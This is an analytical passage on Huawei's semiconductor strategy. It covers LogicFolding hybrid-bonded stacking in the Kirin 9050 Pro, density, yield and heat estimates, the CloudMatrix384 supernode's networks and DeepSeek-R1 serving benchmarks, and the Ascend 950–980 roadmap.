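1. The factory makes the two layers on separate wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring, and with copper pads on top.
2. It polishes both surfaces until the pads are almost level with the insulator around them.
3. A bonding machine turns one wafer over, aligns it with the other and presses them together. The insulators stick to each other.
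4. Heat makes the copper pads expand and fuse.
5. The factory thins the back of one wafer, connects it to the package and cuts the bonded pair into chips.

The pads must be close together, or signals have to make detours to reach them. He Tingbo recommends a bonding pitch of less than about three times the pitch of the chip's top wiring layer. With top wires 720 nm apart, that means about 2 micrometres or less. Huawei reached 1.5 micrometres in its first folded chip, with the wafers aligned to within 0.5 micrometres. This alignment is hard to achieve across a whole wafer, but it is about 300 times looser than the 1.6 nm alignment of the DUV machine that ASML is still allowed to sell to China. Folding therefore lets Huawei add transistors with far less precision than another round of multi-patterning would need.

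At a pitch of 1.5 micrometres there are about 444,000 connections per square millimetre, or about one for every 350 transistors on the N+3 layer by Huawei's count. That is enough to split selected paths between the layers, but not to place every gate freely on either one. TSMC currently offers a 6-micrometre pitch for stacking logic and Intel offers 9, so Huawei fits 16 times as many connections into the same area as TSMC and 36 times as many as Intel. Huawei gets part of this advantage by bonding whole wafers, while TSMC and Intel place individual dies, which they can test first.

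Huawei plans a pitch of 1 micrometre for its 2027 phone chip and eventually 480 nm, according to Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*. The 480 nm pitch would give one connection for every 36 transistors.

### The Kirin 9050 Pro

He Tingbo's paper calls the first folded chip "Kirin 2026". Huawei launched it on 7 September as the Kirin 9050 Pro. Compared with the previous year's Kirin 9030 Pro, the company reports that:

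- transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre of footprint, which is 54%, though Huawei says 55%;
- the fastest core's maximum clock speed rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, or 13%;
- wires in a representative core became about 30% shorter, and the number of buffers that distribute the clock signal fell by more than half;
- on-chip memory ran at more than 40% higher frequency;
- the fastest core's power efficiency improved by 41%.

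The last figure could mean 41% more work per watt, which is 29% less power for the same work, or 41% less power for the same work, which is 69% more work per watt. The July version describes the second, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*, and He Tingbo confirmed it in a further paper in September. She also reported that the same core's power saving was only 23% on Geekbench 6, a public benchmark.

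Most of the 41% saving probably comes from the lower voltage. TechSoda reports that the core's voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts at equal performance. Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, that alone would save 33%, and the shorter wires would only have to reduce the switched capacitance by 12% to account for the rest. The saving applies at the old chip's performance, however. A core running at 3.1 GHz uses some of the time it gained to run faster, which leaves less for lowering the voltage. He Tingbo also attributes more than 5% of the chip's performance to a method of adjusting the clock after manufacture, which doesn't depend on stacking.

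TrendForce reports that in Huawei's tests, the new chip's single-core performance was 24% higher than that of the Kirin 9020, from two generations earlier. Ahmad and Wagner give the 9020's clock speed as 2.5 GHz, and the new chip's increase over that would be enough to explain the gain.

Two groups outside Huawei have opened the shipped chip. Kurnal Insights, which photographs chips, published pictures of two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres (120.65 square millimetres). One holds mainly logic and the other mainly cache, the small, fast memory close to a processor, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Geekerwan, a Chinese technology channel, had a laboratory cut the chip open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that each major block spans both dies. In the fastest core, most of the execution units are on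 the upper die, and their caches are directly beneath the circuits that load and store data.

The teardowns confirm that Huawei ships a stacked processor with its blocks divided between two dies, but they leave some doubt about how much logic Huawei has folded. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input and output circuits. That design is closer to AMD's method of stacking cache than to a circuit whose gates are spread freely over two layers. He Tingbo calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and says it folds only selected critical paths.

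### Density equal to a 1.4 nm process

Huawei expects to match the performance of 1.4 nm chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). The roadmap in He Tingbo's paper supports a narrower claim, a target density of more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, although another passage sets the deadline for roughly the same density at 2035.

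These numbers are higher than the ones that analysts usually quote for SMIC, because Huawei calculates density differently:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

With the 57 nm gate pitch and 228 nm cell height that Ahmad and Wagner measured, this gives 154 million, close to Huawei's starting figure of 155 million. The calculation assumes that the simplest cells cover the whole chip, but according to He Tingbo, cells fill only 68% of the area. Ahmad and Wagner's weighted measure gives 113 million for the same process. On their scale, Huawei's 238 million would be about 174 million, and they put Huawei's 2031 target at 295 million.

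| | Year | Layers of logic or cache | Million transistors per mm² of footprint | Per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1 | 113 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 2 | about 174 | 87 |
| AMD MI450X | 2026 | 2 | 460 | 230 |
| Huawei's target | 2031 | 2, possibly 3 | 295 | 147, or 98 with 3 |

Ahmad and Wagner calculated the theoretical AMD figure by adding the densities of the two TSMC processes stacked in AMD's accelerator. The accelerator is already more than 50% above Huawei's 2031 density target when density is counted Huawei's way. Huawei can claim to match a 1.4 nm process only by comparing its stacked layers with a single TSMC layer.

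The target is plausible. Two full layers on Ahmad and Wagner's hypothetical N+5 process would reach 327 million, and two on N+4 would reach 276 million. But N+5 would need power delivery from the back of the wafer, which SMIC has not yet shown in production. Even if Huawei reaches this density, each transistor will still switch at the speed and energy of an older process, because stacking shortens the wires between transistors but does not improve the transistors.

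### Wafers, yield and cost

Footprint matters in a phone, where space is short. The cost of manufacturing depends more on the total amount of silicon. The Kirin 9050 Pro covers less area than the Kirin 9030 Pro but uses much more silicon:

| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | about 140 mm² | 121 mm² |
| Silicon | about 140 mm² | 241 mm² |
| Transistors, by Huawei's measure | 22 billion | 29 billion |
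| Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | 69% | 53% |
| Working chips per wafer | 312 | 140 |

The last two rows are calculations, because Huawei publishes no comparable figures. They assume that the factory bonds whole wafers. He Tingbo lists wafer-to-wafer bonding among the keywords of the July version, and the two dies are the same size, which is consistent with this method. As with wafer-bonded memory, the factory can't discard bad dies before bonding, so it loses the main advantage of placing two dies side by side. On these assumptions, Huawei needs about 1.7 times as much wafer area per working transistor as before.

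Actual yields may be higher, since designers usually build spare rows into caches to replace faulty ones. He Tingbo reports a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy", but appears to mean the yield of the connections between the layers, not of the finished chips. 凤凰网 notes that Huawei uses the chip only in its Mate 90 Pro Max and more expensive models, and suggests that packaging yields may still be low.

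The calculation looks better for Huawei if N+3 wafers are its scarcest resource. Bùi reports that the upper die is made on N+3 and the lower one on the older N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. If so, one N+3 wafer paired with one N+2 wafer would supply about 280 working chips, with about a fifth more transistors in total than the 312 chips from a single N+3 wafer in the old design. Folding would thus let Huawei produce more transistors per N+3 wafer by adding wafers from an older and probably cheaper process.

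He Tingbo calls the roadmap economically viable but gives no cost figures. Each folded chip needs a second processed wafer, a bonding step and a thinning step, so it almost certainly costs more than a flat one. Bùi adds that about 80,000 vertical connections for power and signals pass through the lower die, and that the clearance around them takes up about 8% of that die's usable area.

### Does a folded chip overheat?

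Stacked layers share one footprint, and heat from one layer has to pass through or around the other to reach the cooling surface. If each layer used as much power as a flat chip, the package would have to remove twice as much heat from the same area. Intel had trouble with heat and yield in Lakefield, a stacked laptop processor from 2020, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).

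In her September paper, He Tingbo replied that a folded chip produces less heat. According to Zhou's summary, about 90% of a phone chip's power goes into switching circuits and charging wires, and the wires now account for most of that. At equal performance, the graphics processor used 58% less power than the previous year's, and the neural processor, which runs AI models, used 66% less. Huawei also avoids placing hot blocks directly above each other.

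Folding accounts for only part of this saving. The neural processor also went from one large core and two small ones to four large cores, which can do the same work at a lower clock speed and voltage. A flat chip with four large cores would save power too, but it would take up more area.

How hard a chip is to cool depends on its power per unit of area as well as its total power. Huawei claims a 5.6% decrease in power density at 0.9 volts, according to Electronics For You. This probably refers to the fastest core, which, judging by TechSoda's figures, shrank to 62.5% of its former area. With 41% less power, the core's power density would be 0.59 ÷ 0.625 = 0.944 of the old value, a decrease of 5.6%. With the 23% saving on Geekbench 6, it would be 0.77 ÷ 0.625 = 1.23, an increase of 23%, so whether the core became easier to cool depends on the test.

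Huawei has seen the problem in another part of the chip, the signal processor. Its power fell by 25% but its area fell by 40%, so its power density rose by 24%. According to Zhou, He Tingbo says a redesign for the 2027 chip uses 47% less power and brings the density below that of the original flat version. This is decent evidence that designers can manage heat in a phone chip. Heat is harder to manage in an AI accelerator, which draws hundreds of watts and may run close to full load for weeks. He Tingbo also acknowledges in the May paper that "τ is a time law, not a joule law", meaning that a system could become ten times faster while using ten times the power.

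### How much is new

Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, sees "little new here". In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026), he writes that HiSilicon has "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding", and that stacking logic has made little progress in five decades because of cost and heat. Caixin reports that Nvidia and TSMC also said the industry had used such stacking for about a decade.

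Stacked chips are already on the market. AMD has sold processors with an extra cache die bonded to them since 2022. In its MI350X accelerator, the compute dies sit on dies that contain cache, input and output circuits and the on-chip network. Apple's M5 Pro uses TSMC's face-to-face hybrid bonding, according to TechInsights' *Chip Observer*.

Ahmad and Wagner think LogicFolding goes further than AMD's designs, because Huawei splits a single logic block between layers to shorten its slowest paths. The Kirin 9050 Pro only partly fits this description, since most of its lower die is cache. But its bonding pitch is much finer than in AMD's products, and dividing every major block between two dies is a step beyond adding a separate cache. 凤凰网 reports that the investment bank Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough and estimated that it narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple in phone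 chips from about four years to three.

Design software may determine how far Huawei can take the method. Existing tools mostly arrange gates on one layer. To fold a whole processor, a tool has to assign each gate to a layer and then check the timing of paths that cross between layers. The two wafers can also differ slightly in transistor speed, which makes the timing harder to guarantee. Hutcheson considers China's progress in such software the biggest unknown. Researchers at Peking University have announced a prototype tool for LogicFolding, and Huawei says it has preliminary tools of its own.

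### Folding in Ascend chips

He Tingbo expects the Ascend 990 to be the first AI chip with LogicFolding, around 2030. Until then, Ascend chips will place dies side by side and use coarser forms of stacking.

Her main reason for stacking AI chips is that a chip's area grows faster than its edges. In today's packages, data and power enter the processor largely through its edges, so a square die made twice as wide has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory connections. If memory were bonded to the face of the die, those connections could grow with the area instead. This would help an Ascend more than denser logic alone, because memory already limits how fast the chip can generate answers. Huawei would still need a supplier that can make such memory in quantity.

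Yield is a larger obstacle than it is in phones. If Huawei bonded two wafers of 400-square-millimetre dies at 0.26 defects per square centimetre, only 12% of the pairs would be free of defects. If it used 200-square-millimetre dies instead, 35% of the pairs would work, and it could test them and place several good ones side by side. Switching off faulty cores would also save some defective pairs.

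Nvidia is likely to stack its logic earlier than Huawei and on a better process. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation in 2028, with at least two layers of logic on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process and more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Huawei's Ascend 970, due late that year, would have a single layer with about 137 million transistors per square millimetre.

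## CloudMatrix384, a machine that offsets weaker chips with more of them

Huawei's Ascend 910C does about a third as much arithmetic as Nvidia's Blackwell processor. In 2025 Huawei responded with CloudMatrix384, a machine that links 384 Ascend 910Cs. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the hardware in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* and measure how fast it runs DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same structure as DeepSeek-V3. They work for Huawei and for SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that sells access to AI models, so the test results are not independent.

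Huawei calls this kind of machine a supernode. In an ordinary cluster, a server typically holds eight AI chips. Zuo and colleagues give the usual memory access speeds as about 256 gigabytes per second within a server and 25 gigabytes per second between servers, so programmers try to keep work that needs constant communication inside one server. A supernode extends the fast network to all its servers. It also gives all their memory one shared set of addresses, so any chip can directly read or write the memory of any other chip or CPU.

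Published chip counts for the machine differ. *IndexServe* (2026), which calls the same hardware Ascend A3, gives 768 NPUs because it counts each of the 910C's two dies separately.

### Sixteen racks and three networks

Twelve racks hold 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs and seven switch chips. The other four racks hold only switches. Three separate networks connect the machine:

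| Network | What it joins | Speed in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedBus (UB), the scale-up network | all 384 chips and 192 CPUs | 392 GB/s per chip |
| Scale-out network | the chips of several supernodes | 50 GB/s per chip |
| Data-centre network | servers, storage and users | 50 GB/s per server |

UB has two tiers of switches. A chip sends its data to the seven switch chips in its own server, and each switch chip has 16 links to the second tier that carry 28 gigabytes per second each. The server can therefore send out 7 × 16 × 28 = 3,136 gigabytes per second. Its eight chips can produce the same amount (8 × 392), so all 384 chips can communicate with other servers at full speed at the same time.

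The second tier also limits the machine to 384 AI chips. Each of the tier's 112 switch chips has 48 ports, one per server, so the network is full at 48 servers of eight AI chips each. A larger machine would need switches with more ports or a third tier.

Zuo and colleagues measured the speed from a single die, and the delay for a message of 512 bytes:

| | Within a server | Between servers |
|---|---|---|
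| Reading another die's memory | 167 GB/s, 1.2 µs | 164 GB/s, 1.9 µs |
| Writing to another die's memory | 137 GB/s, 1.3 µs | 135 GB/s, 2.1 µs |
| Reading a CPU's memory | 151 GB/s, 1.0 µs | 147 GB/s, 1.7 µs |
| Writing to a CPU's memory | 110 GB/s, 1.1 µs | 107 GB/s, 1.9 µs |

Bandwidth falls by no more than 3% between servers, but the delay grows by 58% to 73%. Zuo and colleagues consider the added delay negligible because AI work depends mostly on bandwidth. That holds for large transfers, but when the machine generates answers, it sends many messages of about 7.5 kilobytes. At 164 gigabytes per second, each takes only 0.05 microseconds to transmit, so nearly all of the time is delay unless the software keeps many messages in transit at once.

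### Why the links are optical

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits 72 Blackwell processors into one rack and joins them with copper cables. Copper is cheap and reliable and needs little power, but at the speeds these links run, the signal fades within about two metres. Huawei needed optical links because its machine spans many racks, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

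Because its chips are weaker, Huawei can hardly avoid spreading them across several racks. It needs 231 of them to match the NVL72's arithmetic performance, and at 32 per rack they would fill more than seven racks.

An optical module turns an electrical signal into light at one end of a glass fibre, and another turns it back at the other end. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 modules in CloudMatrix384 and rate them at 400 gigabits per second, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* rates them at 800. Huawei's description of the network fits the lower figure. The 112 second-tier switches have 5,376 ports in total, each with a link of 224 gigabits per second. Each link needs a module at both ends, so if a 400-gigabit module handles two links, these links need 5,376 modules. That is 14 per Ascend chip, the same number Patel and colleagues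 give. The remaining modules presumably serve the other networks.

In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar machine, the DGX H100 NVL256, which would have joined 256 processors through two tiers of switches with optical links. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because the optical modules made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. CloudMatrix384 has thousands of these modules, so if just 1% failed each year, an operator would have to replace 69, more than one a week. For later supernodes, Huawei has turned to near-packaged optics, which move the optical links next to the chip.

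### Five times as many chips

Tom's Hardware reproduces SemiAnalysis's estimates for both machines. The power figures include networking, and the power per chip is the machine's total power divided by its number of chips.

| | One Blackwell | One 910C | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 | Ratio of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit petaFLOPS | 2.5 | 0.78 | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 192 GB | 128 GB | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
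| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 0.35 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 134 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 2.0 kW | 1.5 kW | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |

Huawei's machine has 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's, and each does 31% as much arithmetic as a Blackwell, so the machine's total is 1.7 times Nvidia's. Each chip has two-thirds of a Blackwell's memory and 40% of its memory bandwidth, so the machine has 3.6 times the total memory and 2.1 times the total bandwidth. Huawei's own specification for the chip is slightly lower, at 752 trillion operations per second, which would make the machine's total 289 petaFLOPS (quadrillion operations per second).

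The extra memory suits mixture-of-experts models, but Huawei's lead in arithmetic depends on the number format. Blackwell doubles its speed each time the number of bits is halved, down to 4 bits, which would give the NVL72 about 720 petaFLOPS. The 910C stops at 8 bits, where 384 chips reach 578 petaFLOPS. A model that works well in 4 bits could therefore run faster on the Nvidia machine.

Patel and colleagues call Huawei's scale-up system "arguably a generation ahead" of what Nvidia and AMD were selling in April 2025. It connected far more chips, although each chip's link was less than half as fast as Nvidia's. The GB200 NVL72 is no longer Nvidia's newest machine. Seventy-two of the later B300 processors, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, hold 20.7 terabytes, which reduces CloudMatrix384's advantage in memory capacity from 3.6 times to 2.4.

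### What the extra chips cost in energy and silicon

CloudMatrix384 uses 72% as much power per 910C as the Blackwell machine uses per chip, but does only 31% as much arithmetic. Each operation therefore takes 2.3 times as much energy, so doing 1.7 times as much arithmetic takes 3.9 times the power. In their text, Patel and colleagues give slightly higher figures of 2.5 times the energy per operation and 4.1 times the power.

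The extra power use is smaller for work that depends on memory. Huawei's machine uses 1.8 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per unit of memory capacity. Generating answers should therefore take less extra energy than training or reading prompts.

The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. Nvidia machines with the same 16-bit computing performance would use about 242 kilowatts, so CloudMatrix384 uses about 317 more. Tom's Hardware cites a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, the extra electricity for a year of continuous use would cost about $155,000. That is about 2% of the price of the chips if a 910C costs $20,000, which is what Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT.

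Supplying the power is a larger task. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025. In machines like this one, those chips would draw about 950 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, whereas Nvidia's machines would need about 410 megawatts for the same arithmetic. But Patel and colleagues say that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid, and they conclude that its AI industry is short of chips, not power.

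CloudMatrix384 contains 768 processor dies and 3,072 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 144 dies and 576 stacks in the NVL72. If a Blackwell die measures about 800 square millimetres, Huawei uses 4.4 times as much processor silicon to get 1.7 times the arithmetic performance. Linking the chips lets them work on one large job, but it does not ease the shortage of dies and memory. Huawei's estimated stockpile of 13 million foreign memory stacks would have been enough for about 4,200 machines.

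### How the machine serves DeepSeek-R1

Huawei's serving software divides the machine into three pools. One pool of chips does prefill and another does decode, because the two stages have different bottlenecks. The third pool is the memory attached to the CPUs. It stores the key-value caches of earlier prompts, so the prefill chips don't have to reprocess the same text when a conversation continues or when many users' prompts begin with the same instructions.

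The supernode design makes this third pool more useful because every chip can reach all of it at nearly the same speed. A scheduler can send a request to any free chip instead of the one whose server holds the right cache. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) points out that the fast links to CPU memory could also help with training, since they reduce the overhead of moving the model's parameters and other values that training keeps updating between the chips and that memory.

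For decode, Huawei spreads the model very widely. Besides the 256 experts from which it picks eight per token, DeepSeek-R1 has a shared expert that processes every token. Huawei places these on 160 chips, or 320 dies, with one expert per die in each layer:

- 256 dies hold the 256 different experts.
- 32 dies hold copies of the shared expert.
- 32 dies hold extra copies of the busiest experts.

Huawei calls this arrangement EP320, for 320-way expert parallelism. It shortens the time each die takes to read weights. At 8 bits per parameter, one expert takes up at most 2.6 gigabytes across all layers (671 billion parameters divided by 256), and a die can read that in 1.6 milliseconds. With ten experts on each die, reading them would take about 16 milliseconds per step.

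The arrangement also balances the work. In Huawei's main decode test, the 160 chips handled 15,360 conversations at once. If each conversation adds one token, an average expert receives 15,360 × 8 ÷ 256 = 480 tokens. The shared expert has to process all 15,360 tokens, but it has 32 copies, so each copy also processes 480.

The disadvantage is constant communication. In each layer with experts, the following happens:

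1. The die in charge of a conversation computes attention, the step that relates the new token to the earlier ones, and then selects eight experts.
2. It shortens the token's 7,168 numbers from 16 bits to 8 and writes them into the memory of the dies that hold those experts.
3. Those dies run their experts.
4. They write the results back, and the first die combines them.

Each token requires sending eight messages of 7.5 kilobytes and receiving eight of 14 kilobytes, a total of 172 kilobytes per layer. To reduce the delay, Huawei lets the chip's vector cores, the circuits for simpler calculations, write directly into the memory of other chips, because the usual transfer engine takes longer to start. But communication then occupies circuits that could be computing. *StrataCL* (2026), which presents a communication library for supernodes, likewise says that communication programs run mainly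 on the vector cores.

Huawei compared this with DeepSeek's own communication software on Nvidia H800s. With 256 participants, sending the tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 194 on the H800s, and collecting the results took 149 and 360, respectively. The H800s had to communicate over an ordinary scale-out network, so the comparison shows the value of a large scale-up network. It doesn't show an advantage over the NVL72, which also has one.

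The software splits each batch in two to hide the remaining delay. While it computes attention for one half on 16 of a die's 24 matrix cores, it runs the experts and exchanges data for the other half using the remaining eight. Both steps take about 600 microseconds per layer, so neither half waits long for the other. This raised decode throughput by 6% to 9%, and a similar method raised prefill throughput by 23% to 31%. The decode gain is small partly because communication was already fast.

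Prefill uses groups of 16 chips with ten experts per die. Reading more weights slows prefill only a little, because each read serves thousands of prompt tokens. The chips then send the key-value cache to the decode chips over the scale-out network, so the transfer does not compete with decode traffic on UB.

### Converting the model to INT8

DeepSeek trained the model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C doesn't support. Huawei therefore converts the large matrix multiplications to INT8, which stores whole numbers from -128 to 127 together with a scaling factor. A single very large value would increase the scaling factor and make the rounding too coarse for smaller values, so the software first redistributes such large values. It keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits, and the whole process requires no retraining.

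The converted model lost little or no accuracy on the 16 benchmarks that Zuo and colleagues used to compare it with DeepSeek's official online service. The INT8 version scored lower on 11 of them, but never by more than 0.73 percentage points. It scored 90.8% against the official service's 91.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 79.0% against 78.1% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Its largest lead was 2.1 points, on the Chinese exam test C-Eval. That lead is hard to explain as a benefit of less precise numbers, which suggests that differences of this size can arise from the test conditions.

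### How fast it ran

The speed tests used 256 of the machine's 384 chips, with 160 for decode and six groups of 16 for prefill. Zuo and colleagues measured the two stages separately, mostly with prompts of 4,096 tokens.

With the actual load balancing, the prefill speed was 5,655 tokens per second per chip. The higher reported figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes every expert receives an equal share of the tokens.

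In decode, each chip wrote 1,943 tokens per second, at 49.4 milliseconds per token for each user. The throughput follows from the number of conversations a chip handles at once:

tokens per second = conversations per chip ÷ time per token

With 96 conversations, this gives 96 ÷ 0.0494 = 1,943 tokens per second. To get below 15 milliseconds per token, Huawei had to reduce the number of conversations to eight, and throughput fell to 538 tokens per second. Each user then receives about 67 tokens per second instead of 20, but the operator needs 3.6 times as many chips to produce the same text.

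The model predicts one extra token at each step and checks it in the next. The decode results also assume that 70% of these predictions are correct, so each step yields 1.7 tokens on average. If only half were correct, the speed would be about 1,710 tokens per second.

Reusing old caches made prefill much faster. When the pool already held the caches for 90% of a prompt's tokens, throughput was 2.28 times as high as without caching, and the first token of the answer arrived 59% sooner. DeepSeek has reported reusing caches for more than 56% of prompt tokens in its own service. Fetching the caches over UB instead of the data-centre network raised throughput by up to 1.52 times.

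### Is it more efficient than an H100?

Zuo and colleagues say their system is more efficient than Nvidia's H100 and H800 are in published results, measuring efficiency as tokens per second divided by the chip's theoretical 8-bit speed. That speed is 1,504 trillion operations per second for the 910C and 1,979 trillion for the Nvidia chips. The last column below instead divides decode speed by memory bandwidth, using 3.35 terabytes per second for both Nvidia chips. SGLang is an open-source program for serving language models.

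| | Prefill, tokens/s | Per TFLOPS | Decode, tokens/s | Per TFLOPS | Decode per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, Huawei's software | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 | 607 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 648 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 | 552 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 | 694 |

The H100 was about 11% faster per chip in prefill and 12% faster in decode. Huawei's 910C comes out ahead only when throughput is divided by peak arithmetic speed, which favours the chip with the lower peak. This is a reasonable way to judge software for prefill. Counting two operations per active parameter, the 910C did useful work at about 28% of its peak speed and the H100 at about 24%. The measure makes less sense for decode, which depends more on memory. Per unit of memory bandwidth, the 910C was 6% behind the H100 in decode.

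DeepSeek's test profile on the H800 also beat Huawei's measured prefill result by the paper's measure, 3.96 to 3.76. Zuo and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's load was almost perfectly balanced, and they compare the profile with their projection of 4.45 for Huawei's system instead of the measured result.

The test conditions differed too. The Nvidia systems ran in FP8 and Huawei's in INT8. SGLang handled 128 conversations per chip and took about 55.6 milliseconds per token, while Huawei's system handled 96 and took 49.4. Huawei tuned its software for this one model and machine, but took the Nvidia results from other groups' publications without repeating the tests. DeepSeek's live service handled requests from real users, which are far less regular than a benchmark's.

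The results are still good evidence that Huawei's engineers can use a large share of the 910C's capacity on a model that suits it. They show little about how CloudMatrix384 compares with a GB200 NVL72, because the paper's comparisons are with an older generation of Nvidia chips.

### What Huawei found in production

In August 2025 the group that runs Huawei's cloud service for language models published a second paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). It reports a peak decode speed of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at 50 milliseconds per token, 24% more than the first paper reported. But the prompts were half as long, and 90% of the guessed tokens were correct, while the first paper assumed 70%. At 70%, the same calculation gives about 2,150 tokens per second.

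The group also tried running attention and experts on separate dies, which used all 768 of the machine's dies for decode alone. In that test, the more complicated arrangement reached the same 2,400 tokens per second per chip.

Much of the engineering deals with chips waiting for one another. Every die has to finish its part of a layer before the next layer can begin, so the slowest die determines the speed. In the peak test, collecting the experts' results took 312 microseconds on average but ranged from 165 to 2,939. Exchanging data took about 36% of the total time.

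Uneven demand for experts is one cause. In one layer, the most popular expert received 30 times as many tokens as the average. Huawei's software regularly counts the tokens and copies busy experts to other dies, which cut the time for a pass through the model by more than 40%. Another cause is that Python programs on the CPUs pause now and then to clear unused memory, which could hold up the whole machine. Delays at the first exchange between dies sometimes exceeded 100 milliseconds, so Huawei now schedules the memory clearing itself.

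Faults spread in the same way, since one broken chip can stop all the chips working with it. At first, Huawei restarted the whole group of prefill and decode servers after a failure. Later it could restart the two stages separately, continue decode with fewer chips, and repeat a single step after a brief network fault. If there weren't enough working chips, it shut down prefill servers to keep decode running.

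*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* describes only one production set-up in detail, and it is much smaller than the benchmark systems. It uses 16 servers, half for prefill and half for decode. Decode runs on 64 chips, fewer than Nvidia puts in a single NVL72 rack. The prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and the answers 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each one after that, but Huawei doesn't say how many tokens the chips produced in total.

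## The Ascend 950 and 960 supernodes and their optical links

After CloudMatrix384, Huawei announced supernodes of 8,192 and 15,488 chips. The largest it has shown publicly has 1,024 chips, and the model it plans to sell in 2027 has 4,096. These machines use two newer generations of AI chip, the Ascend 950 and 960.

### The roadmap

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the roadmap in September 2025. A year later David Wang, also a rotating chairman, moved the 960 to an earlier date and added the 980. The original dates below come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), and most of the revised specifications come from ServerNews. PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT for decode and training. Computing speed is in petaFLOPS.

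| Ascend | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | on sale | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | no new date | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4.4 TB/s |
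| 980 | none | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

Huawei says it will keep doubling performance, but a growing share of the gain is in 4-bit arithmetic (FP4). The 2025 plan listed the Ascend 970 at 4 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 8 in FP4. The new plan lowers the FP8 figure to 3.6 and raises the FP4 figure to 14. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, which is enough for running many models but makes training harder.

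The 950 is slower than the 910C at 8 and 16 bits. *ascend 910*, a page of notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, lists the speeds from Huawei's white paper on the chip. The best 950DT does 547 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,034 trillion 8-bit ones, compared with 752 and 1,504 trillion for the 910C, whose dies are much larger. The 950DT's advantages are its FP8 and FP4 formats, somewhat faster memory and links 2.5 times as fast. This fits Xu's projection that an 8,192-chip machine would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip one. It would have 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 80% of a 910C's training work. In inference with FP4, each would do 24% more work than a 910C.

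Many 950s are also slower than the roadmap suggests. The processor has 36 cores for matrix arithmetic, but Huawei sells the 950PR with only 32 or 28 of them active, which gives 919 or 804 trillion FP8 operations per second. The 28-core version also has less memory, 112 gigabytes at 1.4 terabytes per second. The 950DT comes with 36, 32 or 28 active cores and 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory. Offering versions with fewer active cores probably lets Huawei sell dies with faulty cores.

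### Why there are two versions of each chip

The 950PR and 950DT are rated at the same arithmetic speed, so the 950DT's faster memory helps mainly in decode and training. Xu says recommendation systems, like prefill, need a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth.

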